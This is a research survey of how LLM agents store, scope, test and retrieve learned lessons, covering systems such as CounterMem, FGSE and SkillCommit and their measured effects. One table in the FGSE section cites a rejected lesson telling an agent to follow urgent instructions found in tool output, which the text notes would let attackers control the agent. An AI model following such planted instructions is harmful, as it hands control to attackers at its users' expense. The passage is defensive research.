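In the first experiment, a single skill served every task. In all eight streams, the gate accepted the first proposal, a rule about boundaries, and rejected every later one. One of these skills ended by telling the agent to count values with `low <= x <= high`, which is close to the age correction. The gate had seen only boundary tasks when it accepted the rule. Average scores then changed as follows:

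| Family | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Boundary | +0.398 |
| Missing | −0.461 |
| Rotation | −0.234 |
| Tie-breaking | −0.148 |
| Chunk | −0.117 |

The researchers then changed who received the skill without running the agent again. For boundary tasks they used the programs that the agent had already written with the skill, and for all other tasks they used the programs from runs without any learning. The lessons, the gate's decisions and the programs themselves stayed the same. These are the mean scores over each stream:

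| Tasks that receive the boundary skill | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Every task | 0.713 |
| None | 0.775 |
| Boundary tasks only | 0.816 |

The narrow scope scored 0.103 higher than the wide one (95% interval 0.052 to 0.151) and 0.041 higher than no learning (0.022 to 0.056). Boundary tasks make up a ninth of the hidden tests, so the skill's gain of 0.398 on them raises the overall score by 0.044 when only they receive it. When every task receives it, losses on the other families subtract 0.112, for a net change of −0.068. The differences in the table are slightly smaller because the mean includes the score from before the first round.

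The narrow scope was almost certain to win this comparison, because the gate had already found that the skill helped on boundary tasks, and every other task kept its result from the runs without learning. The more useful finding is that the harm was more than twice the benefit. The narrow scope also seems to have missed little, since the four families not listed above did slightly worse with the skill. But every stream learned the same kind of rule first, so other lessons might generalize better.

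### Twenty-seven streams with changing lessons

In the follow-up, which tested more lessons, Cheng and colleagues ran 27 streams, three starting with each family, and let each memory develop separately over all 12 rounds. A skill counts as harmful here if the next overall score falls after the gate accepts it.

| Memory | Mean score | Score on a separate final test | Skills accepted | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
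| No learning | 0.793 | 0.764 | 0 | 0 |
| One skill for all tasks | 0.785 | 0.743 | 12 | 6 |
| One slot per family | 0.848 | 0.862 | 63 | 0 |

Slots raised the mean score by 0.055 over no learning (0.040 to 0.071) and by 0.063 over the shared skill (0.037 to 0.094). They also let the agent learn more, because a skill in its own slot can't affect tasks outside its family, while a new shared skill has to replace the old one without hurting performance on earlier task families.

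When the system accepted every well-formed proposal without testing it, the slots scored 0.871 and the shared skill scored 0.696. Storing untested lessons therefore did no worse on average than using the gate when each lesson stayed with its own family, but it greatly lowered the score when every task received the latest lesson.

The benchmark's own list gives the program each task's family, which a working agent would have to determine for itself. The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier to guess the family from the form of a program's inputs and outputs. When this classifier chose the slots, the mean score fell from 0.848 to 0.810, only slightly above the score without learning. Of the 46 skills accepted in this setup, 8 were harmful.

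Another test kept the final skills fixed and changed which one each task received. The agent scored 0.862 with the right family's skill, 0.764 with no learned skill and 0.686 with another family's skill. The gain came from fewer tasks than the loss because an average stream had learned skills for only 2.3 of the nine families. About a quarter of the tasks could receive the right skill, which raised their scores by nearly 0.4 each, while most tasks could receive a wrong skill, which lowered their scores by roughly 0.08 on average.

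The wrong skills a classifier picks may do more harm than that average. With the same fixed skills, a version of the classifier missed 15 of the 126 tasks that had a suitable skill and gave 47 tasks a wrong one, which lowered the overall score by 0.043. If each missed skill would have added the usual 0.4, each wrong one lowered its task's score by about 0.3. This estimate is rough, but look-alikes could explain the greater harm, since a classifier is most likely to confuse families with similar tasks.

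Two other ways of choosing a skill also did worse than the slots. A memory of the same size scored 0.822 when it picked the skill that shared the most words with the task. Labelling skills in the prompt is also evidently a weaker safeguard than having a program withhold the wrong ones. In a separate comparison, the agent received all the skills, labelled by family, with an instruction to apply only the relevant ones. It scored 0.056 lower than when it received one skill, partly because it then learned different skills. With the skills held fixed, the difference was 0.028, with an interval that almost reached zero.

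The benefit largely disappeared in a repeat of the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.909 without any learning. Slots and a shared skill both scored 0.914. The slots accepted only two skills in 27 streams, partly because many of the editor's responses contained no usable skill. An agent that already gets most tasks right has few lessons whose true scope is worth recording, so it has less to gain from recording scope well.

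### A correction with a condition attached

A family slot is a coarse record of scope, because a lesson may suit only some of the tasks in its family. If "threshold queries" were one family, the age correction would reach requests for people strictly above 18. CounterMem attaches conditions to individual corrections instead. Its method has five steps:

1. When an action fails, a model proposes up to four small edits, each of which changes one part of the action, such as a comparison in a query.
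2. A program runs each edit from a copy of the original state and scores the result. An edit qualifies if it beats the original by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. A model turns the edit into a record containing the situation, the old and new actions, their test results and the conditions for reuse. The record also keeps a running score of how well the correction works on later tasks.
4. On a new task, the agent first drafts an action without memory. The program discards records whose conditions don't fit, then ranks the rest by similarity and past usefulness and keeps up to three.
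5. A small neural network, trained on 2,000 earlier decisions, chooses one of these records or none. If it chooses one, the agent may revise its draft.

Pu and colleagues compared CounterMem with ReasoningBank on four kinds of transfer, using 60 pairs of source and target tasks for each:

| What changes | Example for the age correction |
|---|---|
| The request, in the same database | People aged at least 21 |
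| The database and the request | Orders worth at least 50 in a shop's database |
| The form of the same error | People who are "18 or older" |
| A condition that the correction needs | People strictly above 18 |

CounterMem solved more tasks than ReasoningBank in all four settings. Its success rate was 67.4% in the original environment but 52.6% in a new one, so recording when a correction applies doesn't make it fully portable. CounterMem solved 49.8% of look-alike tasks, and ReasoningBank solved 36.4%. Using a stored record was harmful 11.8% of the time for CounterMem and 27.6% for ReasoningBank.

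These rates may understate the harm. If a record changes the agent's action and the task remains unsolved, the method compares the new score with the previous attempt's. If there was no previous attempt, it counts the use as neutral. So when an agent misapplies a correction on its first attempt and fails the task as a result, the method doesn't count that use as harmful, though paired replay would detect the harm.

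To test the conditions, the researchers removed them from CounterMem's records and kept everything else, including the neural network that chooses a record. Harmful use rose from 11.8% to 34.2% on look-alikes, but only from 4.2% to 6.1% on ordinary tasks. On a benchmark without look-alikes, the conditions would have seemed to make very little difference.

The effect on look-alikes is large partly because of how the researchers made them. A model wrote each look-alike to make the stored condition false, and the researchers kept only those where a check confirmed that it was. The stored condition therefore always distinguished the look-alike from the source task, which it would not do for the column that counts years of life. The experiment showed that a correct condition prevents a lot of harm, but it did not measure how often a model writes a correct one.

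The program also let some records reach the look-alikes. It found at least one record that it classed as eligible on 91.5% of its searches. Either other corrections passed the condition check, or the check often missed false conditions. The experiment removed the conditions from both the program's filter and the text the agent reads, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Why a verified correction can do more harm than vague advice

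Without its condition, a correction that had passed a test did more harm on look-alikes than an ordinary ReasoningBank strategy, at 34.2% against 27.6%. One likely reason is that the correction is so specific. An agent can copy `>=` into a query, whereas advice to compare the operator with the wording makes it check the request again. Vague advice does less damage when it doesn't apply, though it also helps less when it does. A strategy's prose may also mention some of its scope, even though the format doesn't require it.

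What remains of the CounterMem record also fits the look-alike well. A request for people strictly above 18 involves a numeric threshold, and the draft leaves out the boundary value, which is correct here. The neural network had also learned to choose among records that had already passed the condition check, so it was trained less on rejecting the kind of record that now reached it. Retraining it might have reduced the harm.

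The two systems differ in many other ways, and a gap of less than seven points on 60 pairs could be partly chance. Pu and colleagues also wrote their own prompts for the ReasoningBank entries, so the original system might do better or worse. Comparing CounterMem with and without conditions gives much stronger evidence. Still, verification alone doesn't seem to make a lesson safe. When the researchers gave ReasoningBank verified outcomes to learn from, it scored an average of 10.4 points lower than CounterMem across five subjects at the same token budget.

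Another experiment gave verified corrections to the wrong tasks. Pu and colleagues tested two kinds of agent, ReAct, which alternates between acting and reading the results, and Reflexion, and measured how far their scores rose above those of the same agents without retrieval:

| How the system supplies corrections | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the current situation and conditions | +18.5 | +8.2 |
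| At random | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Shuffled, so each goes to a different situation | −1.1 | −0.9 |

Shuffled corrections changed the agent's action 0.21 times per retrieved record, and 0.17 of these changes per record were harmful. Matched corrections changed it 0.29 times per record, and only 0.03 per record were harmful. The agents sometimes ignored a shuffled correction, but about four in five of the changes they did make were harmful, compared with one in ten for matched corrections.

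In 600 paired runs with and without memory, CounterMem solved a net 94 more tasks and ReasoningBank a net 13 more. But matched memories still caused some failures. On programs that need a formal proof of correctness, CounterMem solved 17 tasks that had failed without it and failed 11 that had succeeded without it.

### What repeated rewriting does to conditions

Conditions can disappear after a model has recorded them, because many systems merge similar lessons and replace old wording as new episodes arrive. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of repeated updating on ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 puzzles in one set without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating its memory after each puzzle. After ten passes through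 the set, it solved only ten of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle.

The starting score of 100% overstates the model's ability, because the researchers chose puzzles it had already solved. In a larger experiment with 33 puzzles and ten complete runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten. The fall was clear, though smaller than in the first experiment.

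Stronger models also had this problem. Zhang and colleagues let four models freely inspect, revise and delete their own memories. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, keeping some of its gain. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost all of their gains.

To find the cause, the researchers changed what GPT-5.4 could see and do during an update:

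| What the model may do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewriting in place while leaving the old lessons visible recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points lost. Hiding the old lessons recovered another 20 points, so the main problem may be that early mistakes influence later lessons.

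The researchers also traced individual lessons, and some did lose their conditions. One came from an ExpeL memory for ALFWorld, a simulated household. In the table below, the rules are paraphrased:

| Rounds of rewriting | Votes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | If the task is to examine one object with another, find both and try the direct interaction first |
| 80 | 46 | Choose the simplest action that advances the current subgoal |
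| 200 | 99 | Choose actions that advance the current subgoal, using the nearest feasible item |

The first version has a condition that an agent can check, while the last applies to any task and gives almost no guidance. Its 99 votes overstate its support. ExpeL counts an edit as a vote and doesn't reset the total when the meaning changes, so most of the votes belong to earlier rules.

A second ALFWorld memory began with advice to use the desk lamp for tasks that involve looking at something in the light. After 200 rounds, 21 of its 38 entries included the instruction to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", although only 8 of the 48 test tasks needed a lamp. Over the same rounds, the number of test tasks an agent solved with this memory fell from 41 to 22, close to the 19 it solved without memory. Duplicated entries and lost advice on other tasks probably contributed to the fall.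 A small model, GPT-5-nano, did the rewriting, and a stronger one might have kept more of the conditions on when advice applies.

Rewriting doesn't always widen a lesson. In a puzzle memory with a separate "when to use" field, the main condition of a lesson about objects inside a frame stayed the same through several merges, while the secondary details changed from mirroring the objects to recolouring them and then to moving them. Some lessons in other memories became too narrow, such as one about heating that was written as if the object were always a mug and the destination always a cabinet.

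Repeated rewriting can therefore remove conditions, but it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy this explains. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a variant in which the model can rewrite the advice but not its conditions. Cheng and colleagues' results with slots don't resolve this either, because in the 27 Qwen streams the gate never accepted a replacement for a skill already in its slot.

In the meantime, keeping the source episode alongside the lesson offers some protection, because the episode preserves details that a rewrite may drop. If the words "at least" disappear from the age correction, an agent can recover them from the original request. Raw episodes take up more space, though, and can't all stay in the prompt forever.

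## Testing a lesson to find where it stops holding

A model can record a plausible but wrong condition for when a lesson applies, and repeated rewriting can remove a correct one. CounterMem runs each correction before storing it, but only in the episode it came from, so this test can't show where the correction stops holding. A recorded scope amounts to a prediction that the lesson will help in every situation it covers. A system can test that prediction before storing the lesson by looking for situations within the scope where the lesson fails.

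### Trying to break a lesson before storing it

Tang and colleagues first measured what happens without such tests. Their agent wrote a free-form lesson after each task, and they compared its scores with and without the lesson. Many lessons helped on tasks that needed the same advice in a different form but did harm on look-alike tasks. The researchers also rated each lesson's specificity, with higher ratings for explicit conditions or exceptions. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, both on look-alike tasks and on tasks the agent had already solved. Specific lessons may also differ from broad ones in other ways, so the researchers' rewrites of existing lessons provide better evidence. When they added a condition to lessons that helped on some tasks but did harm on others, many kept much of their benefit and did less harm.

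Their method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), treats each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts. For the age correction, an agent might propose:

- **Precondition:** the query compares a column with a number.
- **Behaviour change:** use `>=`.
- **Expected effect:** the result includes rows equal to the number.
- **Verifier:** a program that compares the returned rows with the correct ones.

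The system applies the lesson temporarily and runs three sets of tests, each with and without it. Eight transfer tests, such as a request for orders worth at least 50, meet the lesson's precondition but differ superficially from the source episode. Sixteen falsification tests, such as a request for people strictly above 18, are designed to expose harm from the lesson. Sixteen regression tests are tasks the agent already solves.

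If $\Delta(x)$ is the lesson's effect on the score of test $x$, the system calculates three statistics:

- the gain $G$, which is the average of $\Delta(x)$ over the transfer tests;
- the failure rate $P$, which is the share of falsification tests where the score drops or the expected effect is missing;
- the damage $D$, which is the average drop over the regression tests, counting improvements as zero.

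Under the default settings, the system stores the lesson if

$$G \ge 0.03, \quad P \le 0.05 \quad \text{and} \quad D \le 0.01.$$

Suppose the agent solves two of the eight transfer tests without the age correction and all eight with it, so $G = 0.75$. Five of the falsification tests ask for a strict comparison, and the correction makes the agent fail all five, so $P = 5/16$, or 31%. The gain is large, but the system can't store the lesson in this form.

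The system can try once to narrow the precondition. It looks for a condition that keeps the tests on which the lesson was safe and excludes those on which it failed. Each condition's score is the share of safe tests it would exclude plus the share of failed tests it would keep. Here "the request includes the threshold" separates the two groups perfectly and scores 0. The system then builds new tests for the narrower lesson, applies the same three limits, and rejects the lesson if it fails any of them.

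Tang and colleagues give a real case of each outcome:

| Proposed lesson | Falsification tests failed | Damage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the user wants a round-trip flight and gives all the details, fill in both dates before searching | 0 of 16 | 0.6% | Stored |
| If the request mentions "reschedule", edit the existing calendar event | 3 of 16 | 2.7% | Narrowed, then stored |
| If a tool's output contains an urgent instruction, follow it | 5 of 16 | 4.9% | Rejected |

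The calendar lesson failed when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or a change to a reminder. It now applies only when exactly one matching event exists and the user wants to change its time. This narrower condition reduced the gain from 10.4% to 7.6%, but the lesson then passed every falsification test. The last lesson would have let an attacker control the agent by planting instructions in a tool's output, and no narrower condition cleanly separated its failures from its successes.

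In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Another 101 had enough gain but failed 22.8% of their falsification tests on average, so selecting on gain alone would have stored nearly twice as many lessons. Removing the falsification tests raised the share of stored lessons that did harm on held-out tasks from 3.6% to 10.6%. It also lowered the success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, from 39.8% to 37.4%. The falsification tests may not account for all of the difference, because the paper also describes the version without them as storing every lesson that improves its source episode, which would remove the other tests too.

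Some falsification tests deliberately violate the lesson's precondition. If the agent recognizes this, it ignores the lesson, so the test checks whether the agent reads the condition correctly, not whether the advice is right. For example, if the precondition is "the request includes the threshold", testing with strict requests, which exclude the threshold, cannot reveal that the correction is wrong for a column that counts years of life.

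### How many tests a scope needs

With 16 falsification tests, one failure is a rate of 6.25%, so the 5% limit allows no failures at all. (The 104 stored lessons failed 1.28% of their tests on average. That is impossible with 16 single runs each, so the researchers presumably ran more tests or combined repeated runs.)

Passing all 16 is still weak evidence. If a lesson fails in a share $p$ of the situations from which the tests come, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

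$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 16 tests, the bound is about 17%. To bring it down to 5%, a lesson needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

which means 59 passes without a failure. More tests catch more bad lessons but also reject more good ones:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 16 tests | Chance of passing 59 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 55% |
| 5% | 44% | 5% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.2% |
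| 20% | 3% | under 0.01% |

A system could tolerate one failure and still establish the 5% bound, but it would need 93 tests. The right number of tests depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a mistake does ten times as much harm as a success does good, 32 tests without a failure can establish that the failure rate is below the break-even point of about 9%. If a mistake does a thousand times as much harm, the lesson must pass about 3,000 tests without a failure.

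Testing many candidates lets more unreliable lessons pass by luck. If an agent proposes 100 lessons that each fail 10% of the time, about 19 will pass 16 tests. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter rule, which replaces the raw failure rate with an upper bound that accounts for testing several candidates. FGSE proposes up to three lessons per episode. With three candidates, and a 5% chance of error divided equally among the three statistics, the bound is 39% after 16 passes without a failure and takes 206 such passes to fall to 5%. Their experiments used the raw rate, so the guarantee doesn't cover the lessons stored in those experiments.

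All these bounds apply only to situations like the tests. FGSE chooses tests that are likely to expose a failure, so a lesson that fails 17% of them may fail much less often in ordinary use. With only about eight tests per lesson, these targeted tests caught roughly twice as many bad lessons as random ones. But if the system never generates a test with a years-of-life column, even 3,000 passes are no evidence that the correction is safe on data with one.

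### Starting narrow and widening

*SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) works in the opposite direction. When its agent fails a task, a model that can see the correct answer writes a short piece of advice, called a patch, without revealing the answer. The agent retries the task with the patch, and the system keeps the patch if the agent succeeds. The model has up to three attempts to write a patch, and 88% of failed tasks yield one that works. At this stage, each patch has been tested on only one task.

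To decide whether a new patch $q$ belongs with an existing skill $p$, the system tries each on the other's tasks. Let $\rho(m, x)$ be 1 if the agent solves task $x$ with advice $m$, and 0 if it doesn't. For a new task $x_t$ and a sample $W$ of up to two tasks that the skill already covers, the compatibility score is

$$C(p, q) = \frac{\rho(p, x_t) + \sum_{x \in W} \rho(q, x)}{1 + |W|}.$$

Suppose a skill for boundary values covers two requests, one for people aged at least 18 and one for people aged 65 or over. A new patch comes from a request for orders worth at least 50. The skill solves the orders request, and the patch solves the request for people aged at least 18 but not the one for people aged 65 or over. The score is $(1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3$, which just reaches the cut-off that He and Yang use for most of their tasks. A model then judges whether the skill and the patch rely on the same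 procedure.

If so, a model writes a wider skill with three fields: when to use it, what to do and when to avoid it. The agent replays every source task with this skill, and the model can revise it twice. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Commit.** The skill solves every source task, and the system stores it.
- **Split.** The skill solves only some of them. If there are enough, the system claims only those tasks, replays them and stores the skill if it solves them all.
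- **Reject.** Neither works, so the system keeps the old skill and the separate patches.

In one case, three versions of a skill solved 5, 6 and 4 of their seven source tasks. The system took the second version, removed the failed task from its stated scope and replayed the other six. All six passed, so the system stored this version beside the original.

He and Yang tested the method on six sets of tasks, which included airline rules, basketball contracts, legal exemptions, logic puzzles and ciphers. These are average scores in per cent:

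| Model using the skills | No skills | Best of six other methods | SkillCommit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.2 | 73.7 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 47.3 | 49.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with skills written by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9 | 43.2 | 69.6 |

The gains are large, and at least some come from avoiding new errors. On 100 airline tasks with DeepSeek, SkillCommit and ExpeL each corrected 24 of the model's errors, but ExpeL introduced eight new ones and SkillCommit introduced none. Replaying merged skills on their source tasks also seems to matter, since accuracy on the basketball tasks fell from 71.1% to 48.9% without it. The basketball test set has only 45 tasks, and He and Yang don't report how much results vary between runs.

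But replay hardly tests the field for exceptions. For example, one skill tells the agent to process a team's player deals in order and update the team's salary total after each one, but not when there is only one deal or when the deals don't affect each other. Replay uses the source tasks, which the skill is meant to help with, so they don't include these situations. It could expose an exception that wrongly excludes a source task, but not one that is missing or too narrow.

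A split supplies the missing kind of evidence, because the task that the skill failed is a real counterexample. In the procedure He and Yang describe, the system removes that task from the skill's list of sources but doesn't ask the model to add an exception that explains the failure. There were no new errors on the airline tasks, which suggests that the skills were seldom misapplied there. On the basketball tasks, SkillCommit corrected 21 errors and introduced two. But each set of test tasks resembles the set that produced its skills, so it may contain few tasks where a skill seems to apply but doesn't.

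The number of replayed tasks is also small, while a skill's condition may cover thousands. Even if five source tasks were a random sample of the tasks that condition covers, passing all five would leave an upper bound of 45% on the skill's failure rate. They are not a random sample, because the model revises the skill until it passes on those same tasks.

### Edits that affect other tasks

A change to a lesson can alter the agent's behaviour on tasks that nobody had in mind. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFocus*, measured this in a system that keeps one skill document for a whole set of tasks. Before editing it, they label every task with its requirements, such as writing a formula into specified cells. Each edit aims at one requirement, so they can compare the tasks that have it with the tasks that don't. These are the results for one edit in each set of tasks, in percentage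 points:

| Set of tasks | Target tasks | Net change | Other tasks | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 93 | +1.1 | 107 | 0.0 |
| Spreadsheets | 89 | +46.1 | 31 | +16.1 |
| Mathematics | 31 | +6.5 | 22 | +4.5 |
| Writing instructions | 3 | 0.0 | 86 | +8.1 |

The spreadsheet edit told the agent to reopen the saved file and check the values in the target cells. This is useful for many spreadsheet tasks, which is probably why others improved too. The last edit, about ending sentences with an emoji, made no difference to the three tasks that required this, but a net seven more of the other tasks succeeded. Some of that gain may be random variation between runs. If the gain is real, a gate that tested only the target tasks would have rejected a helpful edit.

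The net changes for the spreadsheet edit include a few broken tasks. It repaired 42 of the target tasks and broke one, and it repaired seven of the other tasks and broke two. Wang and colleagues accept an edit if it raises the average score both on the tasks that supplied evidence for it and on a separate set, so an edit can be accepted despite breaking a few tasks. FGSE is much stricter, because it limits damage to 1%, and completely breaking one of 16 solved tasks gives damage of 6.25%.

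Wang and colleagues' rule makes sense if breaking a task does about as much harm as repairing one does good. The spreadsheet edit repaired 49 tasks and broke three, so it would do more harm than good overall if the harm from each broken task were more than about 16 times the benefit of each repaired one. A system could use the three broken tasks to look for a condition that prevents the harm, as FGSE does, rather than accept or reject the edit as it stands.

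### Which direction works better

No experiment has compared FGSE with SkillCommit on the same tasks, but their remaining errors should differ. FGSE only narrows a lesson, and its transfer tests all meet the lesson's precondition. If an agent limits the age correction to requests containing "at least", the lesson can pass every test even though it would also help with "18 or older". SkillCommit can reveal this by trying the lesson on another failed task, but it doesn't search for situations where the wider lesson does harm.

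In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried more triples of that kind. The rule was any increasing sequence, so these triples always fit and couldn't show people that their guess was too narrow.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found that language models also tend to propose tests that fit their own guess. Among models that reasoned before answering, prompts to consider opposites or alternatives raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models that proposed more tests fitting their own guess were less likely to find the rule.

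Jhaveri and colleagues note that a test that fits a guessed rule can refute it if the true rule is narrower. Similarly, when a lesson's recorded scope is too wide, tests inside that scope can expose its failures. An agent that starts with a broad scope can therefore learn from tests that meet its own condition, provided they are varied enough. An agent that starts with a narrow scope has to try tasks outside its condition, which models tend not to propose. SkillCommit avoids this problem by taking tasks from other patches instead of asking a model to imagine them.

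Narrowing a lesson also requires treating failures as evidence, which some systems don't do. *SKILLSVOTE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets only successful, reusable discoveries change a library of skills, partly because a failure may come from the environment or the scoring. That is a reasonable concern about a single run, but FGSE reduces it with paired replay.

It seems safer to start with a narrow lesson when mistakes would be serious, but starting with a broad one makes more sense when tests take little effort and counterexamples are easy to generate. A system could combine the two by starting narrow and testing for counterexamples each time it widens a lesson.

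### Who writes the counterexamples

FGSE takes its tests from tasks the agent has already solved, from variations on the source episode and from a language model. It uses only tests that a verifier can score consistently, but a consistent score can still be wrong. Suppose the model that wrote the age correction also writes a test for the club's database and treats the column as storing completed years. The test's expected answer will then contain the same mistake as the lesson, so the verifier will wrongly pass the lesson every time.

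Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured a similar problem in programming. They collected faulty programs written by five language models, excluded those with easily found faults, and had the models write tests for the same tasks. Tests written before any code caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. A model that has just written a lesson is in a similar position, though nobody has shown that the effect is as large for lessons.

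Writing tests before the lesson should therefore help, but even those tests missed three quarters of the faults. A model may misread a task the same way each time, whether or not it can see its earlier answer. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests written by models reflect the models' typical errors and often miss the mistakes people make. Using a different model may therefore help less than using real tasks. In the club's case, a request that staff had already answered correctly would reveal the problem with the column, even if no model had written a test for it.

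Independent scoring also matters. When Tang and colleagues replaced the program that scored the tests with a language model, the share of stored lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 9.4%, almost as high as when they removed the falsification tests.

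## Deciding whether a stored lesson applies now

Even a lesson that has passed its tests can be wrong for the next task, so each time an agent retrieves one, it has to decide whether to follow, adapt or disregard it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* traces many failures to this decision. The skill's advice may be sensible, but the agent follows it without checking that it fits the task, overlooks a condition or relies on something that is no longer true.

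### How sure an agent should be

The break-even rule for incomplete lists of conditions assumed that a lesson gains one point when it is right. More generally, let the gain be $G$ when the lesson applies and the loss $L$ when it doesn't, compared with acting without it. If the lesson applies with probability $p$, the average effect of following it is $pG - (1-p)L$, which is positive if

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}.$$

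When the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to follow the age correction in a report that a colleague will check. If the correction applies, following it saves the colleague 20 minutes of searching for missing people. If it doesn't, the colleague spends five minutes removing extra rows. The agent should therefore follow the correction if the chance that it applies is above 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, even if it probably doesn't apply.

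A shop permanently deletes customer accounts that have been unused for more than 24 months. The same correction would change `>` to `>=`, which would also delete accounts that reached 24 months today. If the shop wants that, the change removes a few accounts slightly sooner, but if it doesn't, the change destroys records the shop can't recover. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 1,000, the threshold for applying the correction is 99.9%. Passing 16 tests falls far short of that, because the failure rate could still be as high as 17%.

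If the correction has a 90% chance of applying, following it saves an average of 17.5 minutes in the report but loses an average of 99.1 units in the deletion. Not using the correction doesn't make the deletion safe, because the agent still has to write a query and might choose `>=` anyway. The agent should ask what the shop means by 24 months before deleting anything.

The formula is simple, but $p$ is hard to estimate. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* describes SkillApt, which estimates the usefulness of each of 20 skills from paired replays of 12 past tasks. A past task $j$ gets a score $y_j$ of 1 if the skill corrected a wrong answer, 0 if it spoiled a right one and ½ if it made no difference. For a new task, SkillApt takes up to five similar past tasks, weights each by its similarity $w_j$, and computes

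$$\frac{0.5 + \sum_j w_j y_j}{1 + \sum_j w_j}.$$

It loads the skill if the result exceeds 0.5, which treats a corrected answer and a spoiled one as equally important. These are the results on 160 new tasks, in per cent:

| How the system decides | Tasks solved | Skill loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Never loads the skill | 81.9 | 0 |
| A model judges from the task and the skill's text | 91.3 | 98.8 |
| SkillApt | 91.3 | 26.3 |
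| SkillApt's method, but recording only success with the skill | 91.3 | 99.4 |
| A model checks written conditions drawn from the same paired runs | 85.6 | 33.1 |

Loading the skills almost every time worked as well as choosing carefully when to load them, because they did so little harm. On the 240 past tasks, they corrected 23 answers, spoiled seven and made no difference to the other 210. Loading them every time would be worthwhile unless a spoiled answer did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a corrected one did good. SkillApt's selectivity mainly reduced the average text per task, from 1,812 tokens to 1,189.

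Selectivity should matter more where mistakes do more harm, but SkillApt's score doesn't work with a very high threshold. The score uses at most five past tasks, so it can't exceed 5.5/6, or 92%, and a system that used the deletion threshold would always abstain. The written conditions did worse than the paired results they came from, but they had to fit into 256 words, so this was a limited test.

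### Missed skills and unnecessary ones

*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents open a skill they need. It covers eight models in two agent systems, Claude Code and Codex, on 177 tasks. An agent saw the skill's name, short description and location, and had to open the file to read the procedure. In Claude Code, the rate of opening the right skill ranged from 32.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 to 97.2% for GPT-5.5.

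The agent system made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate doubled to 65.0% in Codex. Putting the full skill into the prompt also helped, especially for models that seldom opened it themselves. Agents failed more often when the library grew from one skill to ten, mainly by opening no skill.

All 177 tasks fall within a skill's scope, so these rates measure only how often models miss a skill that applies. To test for misapplication, Han and colleagues added 53 tasks that share a topic with a skill but don't need its procedure. Six models attempted them in Claude Code and disagreed on only nine. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened an unnecessary skill on seven of the nine. These two models also opened needed skills most often, so some of their success may come from opening skills readily rather than judging scope well. The test counts every unnecessary opening, whether or not it makes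 the result worse.

Choosing between similar skills seems harder than recognizing that none applies. In *SkillCoach* (2026), most models abstained reliably when no skill was suitable, even with related skills in the library. The researchers also mixed the right skills with 50 others and scored each model's selection from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed skills and wrong ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 when the others were unrelated but 0.59 when they closely resembled the right ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.87 and 0.71, respectively. The most confusing skills included different versions of the same compliance check and scripts whose conditions differed by one minor business rule.

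Memories taken from real software projects cause similar mistakes. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) includes 76 coding tasks that an agent solved without memory in all three attempts. When the researchers ran five memory systems on these tasks, they found 115 failures in which a memory had visibly influenced the mistake. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage.

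### Abstaining by default

A system can reduce such mistakes by ignoring every lesson that fails a set of checks. CAVE-Mem, which Li (2026) describes in *CAVE-Mem*, answers questions about long conversations, collections of facts and stories. It first produces an answer without using lessons, then considers changes that its lessons suggest. A change must pass four checks:

- **Type of memory.** The lesson must suit the kind of text. A lesson about finding someone's latest situation can help with a conversation but mislead in a novel.
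- **Shape of the answer.** The change must give the kind of answer the question asks for. Advice to be concise suits a "where" question but may remove the reason from an answer to "why".
- **Evidence.** The retrieved text must support the new answer, and the change must not lose needed detail, for example by reducing a full date to a year.
- **Past benefit.** Lessons of this type must have improved answers elsewhere. For a question about one conversation, the system uses only results from other conversations.

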